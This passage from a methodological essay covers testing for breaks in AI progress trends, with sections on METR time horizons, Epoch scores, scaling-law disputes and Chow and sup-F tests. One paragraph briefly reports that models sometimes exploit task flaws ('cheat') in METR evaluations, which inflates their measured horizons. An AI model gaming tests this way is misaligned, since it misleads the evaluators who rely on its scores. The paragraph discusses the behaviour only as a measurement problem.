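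Plotting all major releases avoids the selection for luck, because it keeps the disappointing models. But someone has to decide which releases count as major, and they can easily do that after seeing the plot. A company can also split one large upgrade into several small releases, which gives that period more weight in the fit.

A sensible rule for a frontier series is to include each model once, with its public release date and its score at the strongest tested setting. It also sets in advance which developers count and how large a gain makes a new record. A forecaster can then refit the trend with near-misses included, such as every model within 2 points of the record. A bend in the trend that disappears in the refit isn't robust.

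METR warns that it sometimes measures models late or skips them because its capacity is limited. When it skips an intermediate model, the next one it measures looks like a larger jump than it was.

A single company's models can start improving faster because the company is catching up with the frontier, even if the frontier is advancing no faster than before. Naam accepts that Anthropic's public models have improved faster, but thinks much of this came from catching up.

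Unreleased models are the largest gap in any public series. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times, compared with 1.7 in the company's own earlier document, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Adding such models helps only if the dates are comparable. Suppose a forecaster plots old models by release date but unreleased ones by the date training finished, three months before release. If performance rises 14 points a year, the mismatch alone adds a 3.5-point jump at the end of the series, where there is little later data to correct it.

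### METR's changing task suite

The enlargement of METR's task suite in January 2026 produced a new version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, and raised the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. According to METR, the estimates moved mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs, while a change in evaluation software had a relatively small effect. Here are three models measured on both suites:

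| Model | Release | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 9 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | 3 h 57 min |

The estimates for the older models fell and the estimate for the newer one rose. Under the new suite, the doubling time implied by the second and third rows falls from nearly six months to about four, although the models and their release dates are the same. Starting from the first row gives a smaller drop, from about 6.3 months to 5.4. Two-model comparisons are crude, but they show how much a new suite can change the estimated rate of progress. *METR Time Horizons* presented faster estimated progress as the update's main news for people who follow AI, describing growth of about 10 times a year compared with about 3 times before 2024. At least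 some of that difference probably came from the change in suite.

A correction in March 2026 cut recent estimates by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 17%, from 14 hours 30 minutes to just under 12 hours, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell by about 8%. Larger cuts at the end of a series lower its slope, so an analysis that mixes values from before and after the correction can show a bend in the trend caused only by the correction.

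A bigger problem is the limited difficulty of the task suite. A good estimate of the horizon needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite. The 95% interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR more often has to guess how long the longest tasks take people, instead of timing them.

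Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours. If the horizon had kept doubling every 207 days, the old long-run rate, Opus 4.6 should have reached a little over 6 hours. The best estimate is almost twice that, but the interval around it includes 6 hours. So although the Opus 4.6 result did much to create an impression of acceleration, it is compatible with no acceleration.

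Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the ceiling exists only because METR's headline figure requires 50% success, and that requiring 80% leaves plenty of room below it. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of only 70 minutes partly supports this. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β were the same for every model, both horizons would double at the same rate, and switching to 80% would avoid the ceiling with no drawback.

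But β varies between models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. A test could therefore find a break in one series but not the other. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to how well the fitted curve describes short tasks, and one result suggests that it describes them badly. Editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. This happens because a single β is fitted to the whole suite, so better results on short tasks make the curve steeper and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

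An evaluator who catches a model exploiting a flaw in a task can count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure or discard it. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how cheating is scored, and it does not regard any of them as robust. Across METR's models, solving another 6% of the tasks goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon. A model that cheated on 12% of the tasks could therefore have a horizon about four times as long under the most generous rule as under the strictest. If models begin to cheat more in a particular year, a change in the scoring rule could create or conceal a break.

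Errors in the human times matter less for the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-estimated those times with their uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic plot up or down without changing its slope.

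A bias that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, METR may have used stronger programmers on harder tasks. If they worked twice as fast as the programmers who did the short tasks, the longest horizons would be half as long as they should be, and the trend would be missing one doubling. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

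In March 2026, Cotra expected METR to struggle to create similar software tasks long enough to measure the models due by the end of the year. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes much longer new tasks, but the times humans need to complete them are estimates. Forecasters would therefore need to check any break that appears when measurement shifts to the new tasks against models measured on both the old and new suites.

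The update also includes tasks meant to measure judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave more room for improvement than the old suite, which had almost none left, but there is no earlier series to connect them to, so they can't yet show whether progress in judgement has sped up or slowed down. For now, the evidence of continued exponential growth comes from tasks whose results a computer can check.

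### Old models with new ECI scores

Epoch AI's joint fit revises old ECI scores even when nobody announces a new edition. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in a table with data up to December 2025 and 126.2 in the September 2026 table. Over successive editions, o1 rose from 142.3 to 142.7. GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition, though it scored 2.7 on Epoch AI's original scale.

Small revisions matter most at the ends of a short series. Putting GPT-4's earlier score back into the September table raises the slope of the line through the five records up to June 2024 from 2.3 to 2.6 points a year. This increase is far too small to explain a later rate of 14 points a year, but it could change the result of a test for a modest break. A forecaster should take every score from the same edition of the table and save a copy, since the live version may change.

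### A change of question in the US Census survey

Model evaluations change in so many ways at once that it is hard to isolate the effect of a change in the measuring instrument. A survey of AI adoption gives a simpler example. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025, it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then widened the question to include any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 17%.

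On the new question, the share later rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or half a point a month. At that rate, the jump equaled more than a year of growth. A test for a structural break would easily detect the jump and date it correctly, but we couldn't use the result to determine whether businesses had started to adopt AI faster.

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate trend to the data from each version of the question and compare the slopes. Another is to allow a level shift in November 2025 and test for a slope change as well. Neither is perfect, because the wider question also counts firms that use AI only for tasks such as marketing or office work, and adoption there may grow at a different rate. Asking the same firms both questions for a few months would help separate the effect of the wider question from a real change in adoption. In AI evaluation, the equivalent is to run the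 same models on the old and new task suites.

### Checks to run before testing for a break

1. List every change to the tasks, scoring rules, evaluation software and estimation method, with dates. Compare the list with the suspected breakpoint.
2. Use scores from a single edition of the measure. If the series has to cross editions, estimate the difference from models that appear in both, including weak and strong ones.
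3. Repeat the fit on another reasonable scale, and on a second measure that does not share the first one's tasks.
4. Leave out tasks or benchmarks introduced near the suspected break and see how much of the bend remains.
5. Simulate steady progress on the actual mix of tasks. If the simulated scores bend at the same place, the observed bend says little about AI.
6. Remove models close to the ceiling, or carry their full intervals through the analysis instead of using the best estimates.
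7. Score cheating under each defensible rule, using the same rule for old and new models.
8. Refit with near-misses and late measurements included, and never count repeated daily values as separate observations.

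## Bends in the curve of performance against scale

Plotting performance against compute, model size or data removes the effects of spending surges and delayed releases, but experimenters' choices can still affect the curve. Scaling laws usually come from small training runs, and a mistake in setting up or measuring those runs can tilt or bend the fitted curve. The best-known example concerns how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data.

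### Kaplan and Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 study from the first section, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of training data as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both grow as roughly C^0.50. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after the model Hoffmann's team built on the strength of it. The two laws give a developer with 100 times more compute very different advice:

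| Law | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 29 times more | 3.5 times more |
| Chinchilla | 10 times more | 10 times more |

Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Chinchilla, with about 70 billion parameters, then outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of compute. The way language models learn had not changed between the two studies.

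To find the cause, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected its suspected flaws one at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two datasets. The table gives the exponent for the best number of parameters after each change:

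| Version of the experiment | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute count includes the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate falls over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings suit each model size, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The first row matches Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes a later adjustment for batch size.

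Three flaws account for most of the gap. First, Kaplan's compute count left out the model's final layer, which understated the total by about 10% for larger models and 90% for the smallest. Making small models look smaller than they are makes the best size seem to grow faster with compute. Second, every model had a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) gradually rises. For many small models, it was close to or longer than the ideal length of the whole training run, so they needed extra data to get past it. Third, every model processed about half a million tokens between adjustments, so the small ones got only a few hundred adjustments. Correcting the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the gap, barely changed the exponent.

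Each flaw hurt small models more than large ones, which tilted the fitted line. The usual statistics did not reveal the problem. R², the share of variation that a fit explains, was 0.998 and 0.999 in the flawed version and 0.998 and 0.997 in the fully corrected one. The 95% interval for the flawed exponent on OpenWebText2 ran from 0.82 to 0.90, far from the corrected value.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly through algebra. Kaplan's parameter count excluded the embedding, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers, which makes up a large share of a small model's parameters. Pearce and Song converted the Chinchilla law to Kaplan's way of counting and simulated models over Kaplan's range of sizes. The resulting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78.

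In those units, the relation is not a power law. By Pearce and Song's formula, the exponent is about 0.76 for tiny models, rises to nearly 1 at around 2 million parameters, and then falls towards 0.51. A researcher could use sound statistics to find a bend in such data, and the bend would come entirely from the counting rule.

The counting accounts for somewhat less than half of the correction in Porian and colleagues' sequence and nearly all of it in Pearce and Song's analysis, though Porian's share depends on the order of the steps. The shares differ partly because Porian's team started from the raw exponent, while Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, which already included Kaplan's adjustment for batch size.

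In more recent experiments, tuning mattered far more than how parameters were counted. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws for loss to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. All six ways they tried of counting parameters gave a reasonable law, but the results depended heavily on how many training configurations they tried at each size. With 4, no law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy to estimate one. A law emerged with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

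Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of finding a near-best configuration for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. With too little tuning, the measured loss of small models tends to be too high, which makes scaling look more effective than it is. These results do not refute Pearce and Song, who asked how to split compute between parameters and data. Predicting loss is a different problem and may be less sensitive to how parameters are counted.

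Even the corrected law has uncertain constants. Pearce and Song compare Hoffmann's published values with a 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, who claimed to fix minor errors in the fitting. The exponent for parameters moves only from 0.46 to 0.51, but the loss floor rises from 1.69 to 1.82. For a model with a loss of 2.0, further scaling could remove at most 0.31 under the first set of constants and 0.18 under the second.

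The floor makes forecasting difficult because it affects the curve most at scales where there are no data. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to several independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales. They also compared two transformer designs that differ in the position of a normalisation step. The design that does worse at every tested size eventually overtakes the other if each has its own floor, but never does if they share one.

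Developers who adopted the Chinchilla correction also got a lower loss from the same compute. This gain is part of the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A plot of loss against compute for leading models could therefore show a drop after 2022, even if loss still depended on parameters and data as before.

### A formula for curves that bend

Some curves do bend for reasons other than the experimental set-up. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

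y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ × fᵢ)

Here x is whatever the developer scales up, such as compute or training data, and y is the error or another measure of performance. The symbol ∏ means that there is one factor in brackets for each break, numbered i = 1 to n, all multiplied together. The constants have these roles:

- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows, like the floor L∞
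- b sets the height of the curve
- c₀ is the steepness of the first segment on a plot with two logarithmic axes
- cᵢ is the change in steepness at break i
- dᵢ is the scale at which break i occurs
- fᵢ is the width of the break, with small values making it sharp

With no breaks, this is the ordinary power law with a floor. If cᵢ is negative, the curve flattens after the break or even turns upwards, which an ordinary power law cannot do.

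Take a curve with a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0.1 and a single break at d₁ = 1,000, where the steepness increases by c₁ = 0.4. The table compares a sharp break (f₁ = 0.1) and a gradual one (f₁ = 1) with the same curve without a break:

| Scale x | No break | Sharp break | Gradual break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.791 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.380 |
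| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.158 | 0.153 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

For example, at x = 10,000 with the sharp break, the original power law gives 10,000^(−0.1), or 0.398. The factor for the break is (1 + 10¹⁰)^(−0.04), also 0.398, and their product is 0.158. Each tenfold increase in scale cuts the error by 21% before the break and by 68% well after it.

A formula with this many constants will fit past data well almost regardless of whether it is right, so the useful test is how well it predicts performance at scales beyond the fitted points. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas on a public benchmark of scaling curves, most of which show error falling as training data increases. The broken law extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification curves, compared with 14% for the runner-up, and on 75% of the language curves, compared with 10% for the runner-up.

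However, the formula that wins most often can still have large errors. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports average errors for the same formulas. On the image curves, the broken law typically missed by 4.1%, while the best of the simpler formulas, which allows a flat start before the decline, missed by 4.2%. On 192 curves from training large language models, the broken law missed by about 10%, against 4% for that simpler formula. The broken law's extra constants usually improve the extrapolation a little, but they can also make it much less accurate.

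### Sharp breaks beyond the data

If the experiments in the worked example stopped at x = 500, half the scale at which the break occurs, the curve with the gradual break would already be 15% below the unbroken one, and careful measurement would detect the difference. The curve with the sharp break would be only 0.004% below, a difference small enough to be hidden by ordinary variation between training runs. Data from the sharp-break curve would fit a break at 1,000, a break at 10,000 or no break about equally well, and could not be used to estimate how steep the curve is after the break.

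Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this limit by training small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples. The performance curve becomes much steeper at around 415 examples. They trained more than 1,000 models at each dataset size to average out random variation, but could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fitted points included datasets of at least 720 examples, well past the break.

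They then removed the noise by generating points from the fitted formula. Extrapolation still failed unless the points extended to about 415. Noise therefore explains why they needed data up to 720 instead of 415, but the remaining barrier is the sharpness of the break. In principle, infinitely precise measurements could detect the break at any scale, because the formula always contains a trace of it. In the worked example, the trace at x = 100 is about four parts in a trillion.

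Points from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting performance well after it, so Caballero and colleagues sometimes dropped them and fitted only the later part of the curve. In other cases, they had only one point beyond the last break and needed the earlier data, because a single point isn't enough to determine a curve.

### Bayesian extrapolation

A forecaster who cannot detect a future break from the data can still use knowledge of how other scaling curves have behaved. A Bayesian method expresses this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible curves before the data are taken into account. The method also gives a range of outcomes instead of a single best curve.

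Lee and colleagues used a *prior-data fitted network*, a transformer that learns to make such predictions from artificial examples. They generated 1.6 million artificial curves, showed the network the first part of each, and trained it to predict the rest. The curves came in three shapes:

- *down*: a steady fall with no break
- *down-down*: a fall with one to three breaks
- *down-up-down*: a fall, a temporary rise and another fall

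The third shape, called *double descent*, occurs in experiments when increasing model size or training makes the error worse before it improves again.

They compared the network with direct fits of the broken law and simpler formulas. The comparison also included Bayesian versions of those formulas, which they estimated by random sampling, and an earlier network for predicting how a model improves during training. The table gives the typical percentage miss for four of the methods:

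| Method | Image tasks | Language tasks | Large language models | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 8.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 11.4 |
| Broken law, direct fit | 4.1 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Broken law, Bayesian fit | 6.5 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Prior-data fitted network | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

On machine-translation curves, the network was less accurate than a Bayesian version of the flat-start formula, with an error of 2.5% against 1.4%. Lee and colleagues suspect that these curves are so simple that allowing for complicated shapes makes the forecasts worse. Their comparison of priors supports the view that allowing for breaks can reduce accuracy when none occur. Adding the down-up-down shape reduced the error on double-descent curves from 5.1% to 3.3% but raised it on language tasks from 1.5% to 1.9%.

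They also checked *calibration*, meaning whether outcomes fall within a method's 90% range about 90% of the time, and likewise for other confidence levels. The network had the lowest calibration error on three of the four groups of curves, while the Bayesian flat-start formula did better on image tasks. But the remaining errors are large, with stated confidence and actual frequency typically differing by 23 to 34 percentage points if the published scores are averages of squared gaps, as the paper's formula implies.

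Double descent shows that the improvement comes from the curves the network was trained on. When the visible part of the curve ends while the error is rising, the broken law extends the rise indefinitely. The network predicts that the error will start falling again at some uncertain point, because every rising curve in its training data did so. When the visible part ends during the first fall, the network fails to predict the rise.

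That failure follows from a deliberate choice by Lee and colleagues, who arranged the training examples so that a falling curve never had another break after the visible part. They reasoned that almost anything could follow an unexpected break, so allowing for one would make the predictions too vague to use. The choice is defensible for planning a training run, but it means that the network's ranges leave out the risk that the addition experiment revealed. Someone who thinks another break is likely would have to widen those ranges.

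### Sudden jumps in downstream tasks

Most scaling laws predict loss, but users care about *downstream tasks*, such as answering questions or solving mathematics problems. On some of these tasks, small models do no better than chance, and scores rise quickly only beyond a certain scale. Wei and colleagues drew attention to these jumps in 2022 and called them *emergence*. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create them.

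The mechanism is the same one that can bend the time horizon when tasks have many steps. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long, the scorer gives credit only if every token is right, and errors on different tokens are independent. As a developer scales up the model, the error rate per token halves at each stage:

| Tokens right | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 1% | 12% | 36% | 60% |

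Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired an ability, although its accuracy per token had improved steadily. If this is the cause of a bend, a forecaster can extrapolate accuracy per token and use it to calculate accuracy on whole answers.

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe some as "stubbornly emergent". In the addition experiment, Caballero and colleagues also found two breaks in the curve when they tracked the models during training using cross-entropy, a loss that gives credit for partial improvement. All-or-nothing scoring explains some jumps and makes others look sharper, but nobody has shown that it explains all of them.

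In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They found a simple relation between a model's loss and its task score for only 18 of them (39%). The other 28 included tasks on which scores jumped, fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. Smooth extrapolation would therefore be unsafe on 61% of the tasks, though a smaller share had a structural break.

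The 39% also depends on the set-up. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study with different models and test formats, and at least three behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but seemed to have none in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

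The text used to measure loss can change the conclusion. When researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

These findings seem to conflict with the 2026 experiments, in which Lourie and colleagues treat loss as a reliable guide to ability. The difference is that they hold the training data fixed. They cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models trained on the same data had about the same abilities whenever they had the same loss, even if their sizes, designs or tokenisers differed. When Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy against loss for their own small models, both transformer designs also followed a common line.

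Changing the training data breaks the correspondence between loss and benchmark scores. A developer who trains a larger model on the same mixture of text can compare it with earlier models by its predicted loss, even without knowing which abilities a lower loss will bring. If the next model is also trained on more code and mathematics, its benchmark scores may depart from the old trend while its loss follows the predicted curve.

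## Testing for a break and estimating its date

After ruling out changes in the measuring instrument, a forecaster checks whether a bend is bigger than chance would produce. The right test depends on what the forecaster knew before looking at the data. Someone who can name the date of the break in advance needs less evidence than someone who has to search for it.

### The Chow test for a known date

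The economist Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and computes

F = [(RSS − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n − 2k)]

RSS is the residual sum of squares for the single line, and RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the residual sums of squares for the separate lines. There are n points, and each line has k = 2 coefficients, its level and slope. The top of the fraction is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the remaining noise. Without a break, F is usually around 1. Statistical tables give the value that F exceeds only 5% of the time when there is no break.

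The test assumes that:

- the date comes from outside the data, such as the day a new law took effect
- the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution
- the errors are equally large before and after the date
- there are more than k points on each side

The 18 models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, are a good worked example. The split comes just before 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the series. The scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 table.

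| Line fitted to | Models | Points per year | Residual sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 18 | 13.6 | 166.7 |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 13 | 14.2 | 14.7 |

Fitting separate lines reduces the residual sum of squares by 147.4, or 73.7 per extra coefficient. The remaining residual variance is 19.3 / 14, or about 1.38, so F is 53.5. The 5% threshold for 2 and 14 degrees of freedom is 3.7. If all the assumptions held, an F this large would occur without a break about three times in ten million.

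A large F can result from a change in level, in slope, or in both. To test the slope separately, we can fit two parallel lines, which allow a jump in September 2024 but no change in rate. Letting the slopes differ reduces the residual sum of squares from 132.7 to 19.3, which gives an F of 82 for the slope alone, against a threshold of 4.6. Taken at face value, this is very strong evidence that progress sped up.

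### How far to trust the result

The apparent speed-up depends heavily on one model. GPT-4 came out almost a year before the next record, while the other four early models came out within four months of one another. Without GPT-4, the early slope rises from 2.3 to 11.5 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the later slope of 14.2, and the F statistic falls from 53.5 to 7.1. The remaining break is mostly a jump of nearly 5 points, with no clear change in rate.

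There is no good reason to discard GPT-4, which was the best model of its time. The longer history in the second section also suggests slower progress before 2024, though its early scores are less reliable. But if the choice between a level shift and a slope change depends on one observation out of 18, "three in ten million" greatly overstates the certainty.

GPT-4's score is an estimate, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. Using the bottom of that range raises the early slope to 6.9 points a year, and using the top makes the slope slightly negative. F is still 30 with the lower score, so an error in this score alone probably did not create the break.

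A more thorough check would repeat the test on many plausible versions of the full set of scores, because errors in the index are related across models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a switch on 4 November 2026 to a Bayesian model for the index, which may make this check easier because it is meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates. The scores tested here predate the switch.

The errors may also depend on one another, because a record that is high by luck takes longer to beat. If neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimates would roughly triple for a slowly changing series, and the F of 53.5 would be equivalent to about 18. But the correlation between neighbouring residuals among the 13 later models is close to zero. Thirteen points are too few to rule out moderate dependence, but there is no sign of dependence strong enough to account for the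 result.

The equal-variance assumption also looks reasonable. The residual variance is 1.5 before the split and 1.3 after it, though the pre-split estimate uses only five points.

The choice of date remains a problem because analysts singled out the release of the first reasoning models, in September 2024, after seeing that scores had risen quickly. The release is an event outside the data, so this date is more defensible than one picked off the graph. But if progress had sped up after another event, such as the release of GPT-4o or the spending surge of 2023, people would have tested that date instead.

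### Searching for an unknown date

When the date is unknown, the forecaster can compute F for every admissible date and take the largest value. Econometricians call this a *sup-F* test, from "supremum". Dates very near the ends are inadmissible because a line through two points fits perfectly and contains no information about noise. A common rule excludes 15% of the data at each end. With 18 models, this means leaving at least three on each side and trying 13 splits:

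| First model after the split | Release | F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 32.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 35.5 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 53.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.2 |
| Each later split | June 2025 onwards | 1.2 or less |

The largest value is at the date analysts had already chosen, but the ordinary threshold of 3.7 no longer applies, because it limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% only for a single test. With 13 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 49%. Neighbouring splits share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still several times 5%.

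Donald Andrews worked out suitable thresholds in 1993. With two coefficients and 15% of the sample excluded at each end, the 5% threshold is about 5.9 on the F scale. He derived it for large samples and explanatory variables without a trend. Here the sample is eighteen models and the explanatory variable is calendar time, which has a trend, so 5.9 is only a rough guide.

A cruder method works in small samples if the errors are independent and normal. It divides the 5% risk of a false positive among the 13 splits, which raises the threshold to 8.5. This is stricter than necessary because the tests overlap. The largest F is 53.5 for the full series, well above the threshold. Without GPT-4 it is 7.1, which is above Andrews's threshold but below the stricter one. Adjusting for the search over dates therefore matters little for the full series but a lot when GPT-4 is excluded.

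Simulation gives a better threshold. The forecaster generates thousands of series with the actual release dates and a constant rate of progress, adds realistic noise and searches each one for a break. The 5% threshold is the value that the largest F exceeds in 5% of the simulated series. The simulation can also copy other features of the data, such as the rule that only record-setting models count.

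The split with the largest F is also the least-squares estimate of the break date, because it leaves the smallest residual sum of squares. Moving the split one model earlier raises that sum by 42%, and moving it one model later nearly triples it. This makes a later break much less plausible than an earlier one.

Even if the best split is right, the data only place the break somewhere between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June) and o1-mini (12 September), because every date in those 12 weeks gives the same fit. A forecaster should report the whole gap, along with any neighbouring splits that fit almost as well.

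### Looking for several breaks

A series may have more than one break, and searching for a single one can then give a misleading date or miss both. For example, a speed-up followed by a slowdown can leave similar average slopes in the two halves of the data. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the usual procedure for this problem:

1. Choose the smallest number of points that a regime may contain and the largest number of breaks to consider.
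2. Fit a line to every admissible run of consecutive points and record its residual sum of squares.
3. For each number of breaks, find the combination of runs that covers the series with the smallest total.
4. Add a break only if it improves the fit by more than a search through noise would be likely to.

Dynamic programming speeds up the third step by reusing the results for shorter stretches. The speedup hardly matters with 18 models and at least three per regime, because there are only 55 ways to place two breaks, but it makes an otherwise slow search practical when there are hundreds of observations. The errors have to meet conditions similar to those for the single-break tests, and every regime needs enough data to estimate its own line.

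For the index, the best pair of breaks keeps the one in September 2024 and adds another between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in October. The slope rises from 14.0 to 18.3 points a year at the second break. But the F statistic for adding this break is only 3.8, below even the threshold of 4.3 for a date chosen in advance. The table therefore provides little evidence that progress sped up again in late 2025.

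A very different pair of breaks fits almost as well, with a total residual sum of squares of 12.7, compared with 12.6 for the best pair. In this alternative, progress is slow up to April 2024, steep from May to December at 24 points a year, and steadier from March 2025. The best pair has a new speed-up in 2025, while the alternative has a temporary burst in 2024, so their forecasts would differ. Eighteen data points are not enough to choose between histories this detailed.

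### Hinge models and jump models

The Chow test fits a *jump model*, which has two unconnected lines, so the level can jump at the break. In a *hinge model*, the lines must meet, so only the slope can change at the break. A hinge model makes sense when a break affects the growth of an input, such as spending, that cannot itself jump overnight. A jump model makes more sense when a new method gives an immediate gain.

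Whether the model allows a jump affects the estimated date. If we extend the later line for the index backwards, it meets the earlier one in January 2024, eight months before o1-mini came out. A hinge model can fit a sudden jump only by starting the steeper line early, so it dates the break too early.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) from the first section can compare the two models with each other and with simpler ones, and a lower BIC is better. In the table, the break date counts as a parameter, and each side of a jump must have at least three AI models.

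| Model | Parameters | Residual sum of squares | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 166.7 | 45.8 |
| Level shift only, best date | 4 | 121.2 | 45.9 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 89.3 | 37.5 |
| Hinge, best date | 4 | 30.9 | 21.3 |
| Jump in level and slope, best date | 5 | 19.3 | 15.7 |

The jump model has the best BIC, with a lead of 5.6 over the hinge model. This corresponds to odds of about 16 to 1 if both were equally plausible at the start. The odds are rough because BIC is a large-sample approximation and a break date does not behave like an ordinary parameter. Trying many dates gives a model more chances to fit noise than adding one fixed coefficient would, so BIC can penalize models with breaks too little.

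The best hinge also leaves only GPT-4 on the first line, so every bend date from just after GPT-4's release to 29 February 2024 fits equally well. The early slope could be almost anything, depending on where in that range we put the bend. Moving the bend to 9 April 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo came out, raises the BIC only to 22.9. The hinge model supports faster progress from 2024, but we can't trust the exact date of the bend.

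In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted both kinds of model. Its "reasoning split" allows a jump by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning AI models. For its piecewise model, which does not allow a jump, it used BIC to choose between a straight line and a hinge. Analysts using the same scores can get different break dates simply because only one of their models allows a jump.

### When a smooth acceleration looks like a break

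A smooth acceleration can also produce a large F. The first section's invented series is an example:

10, 11.5, 13.5, 16, 19, 22.5, 26.5, 31

Splitting the series after year 4 gives slopes of 2 and 4, so progress seems to have doubled in speed. The residual sum of squares falls from 10.5 to 0.5, and the Chow test gives an F statistic of 40, against a threshold of 6.9. A forecaster who relied only on this test would report a highly significant break, even though the series has none.

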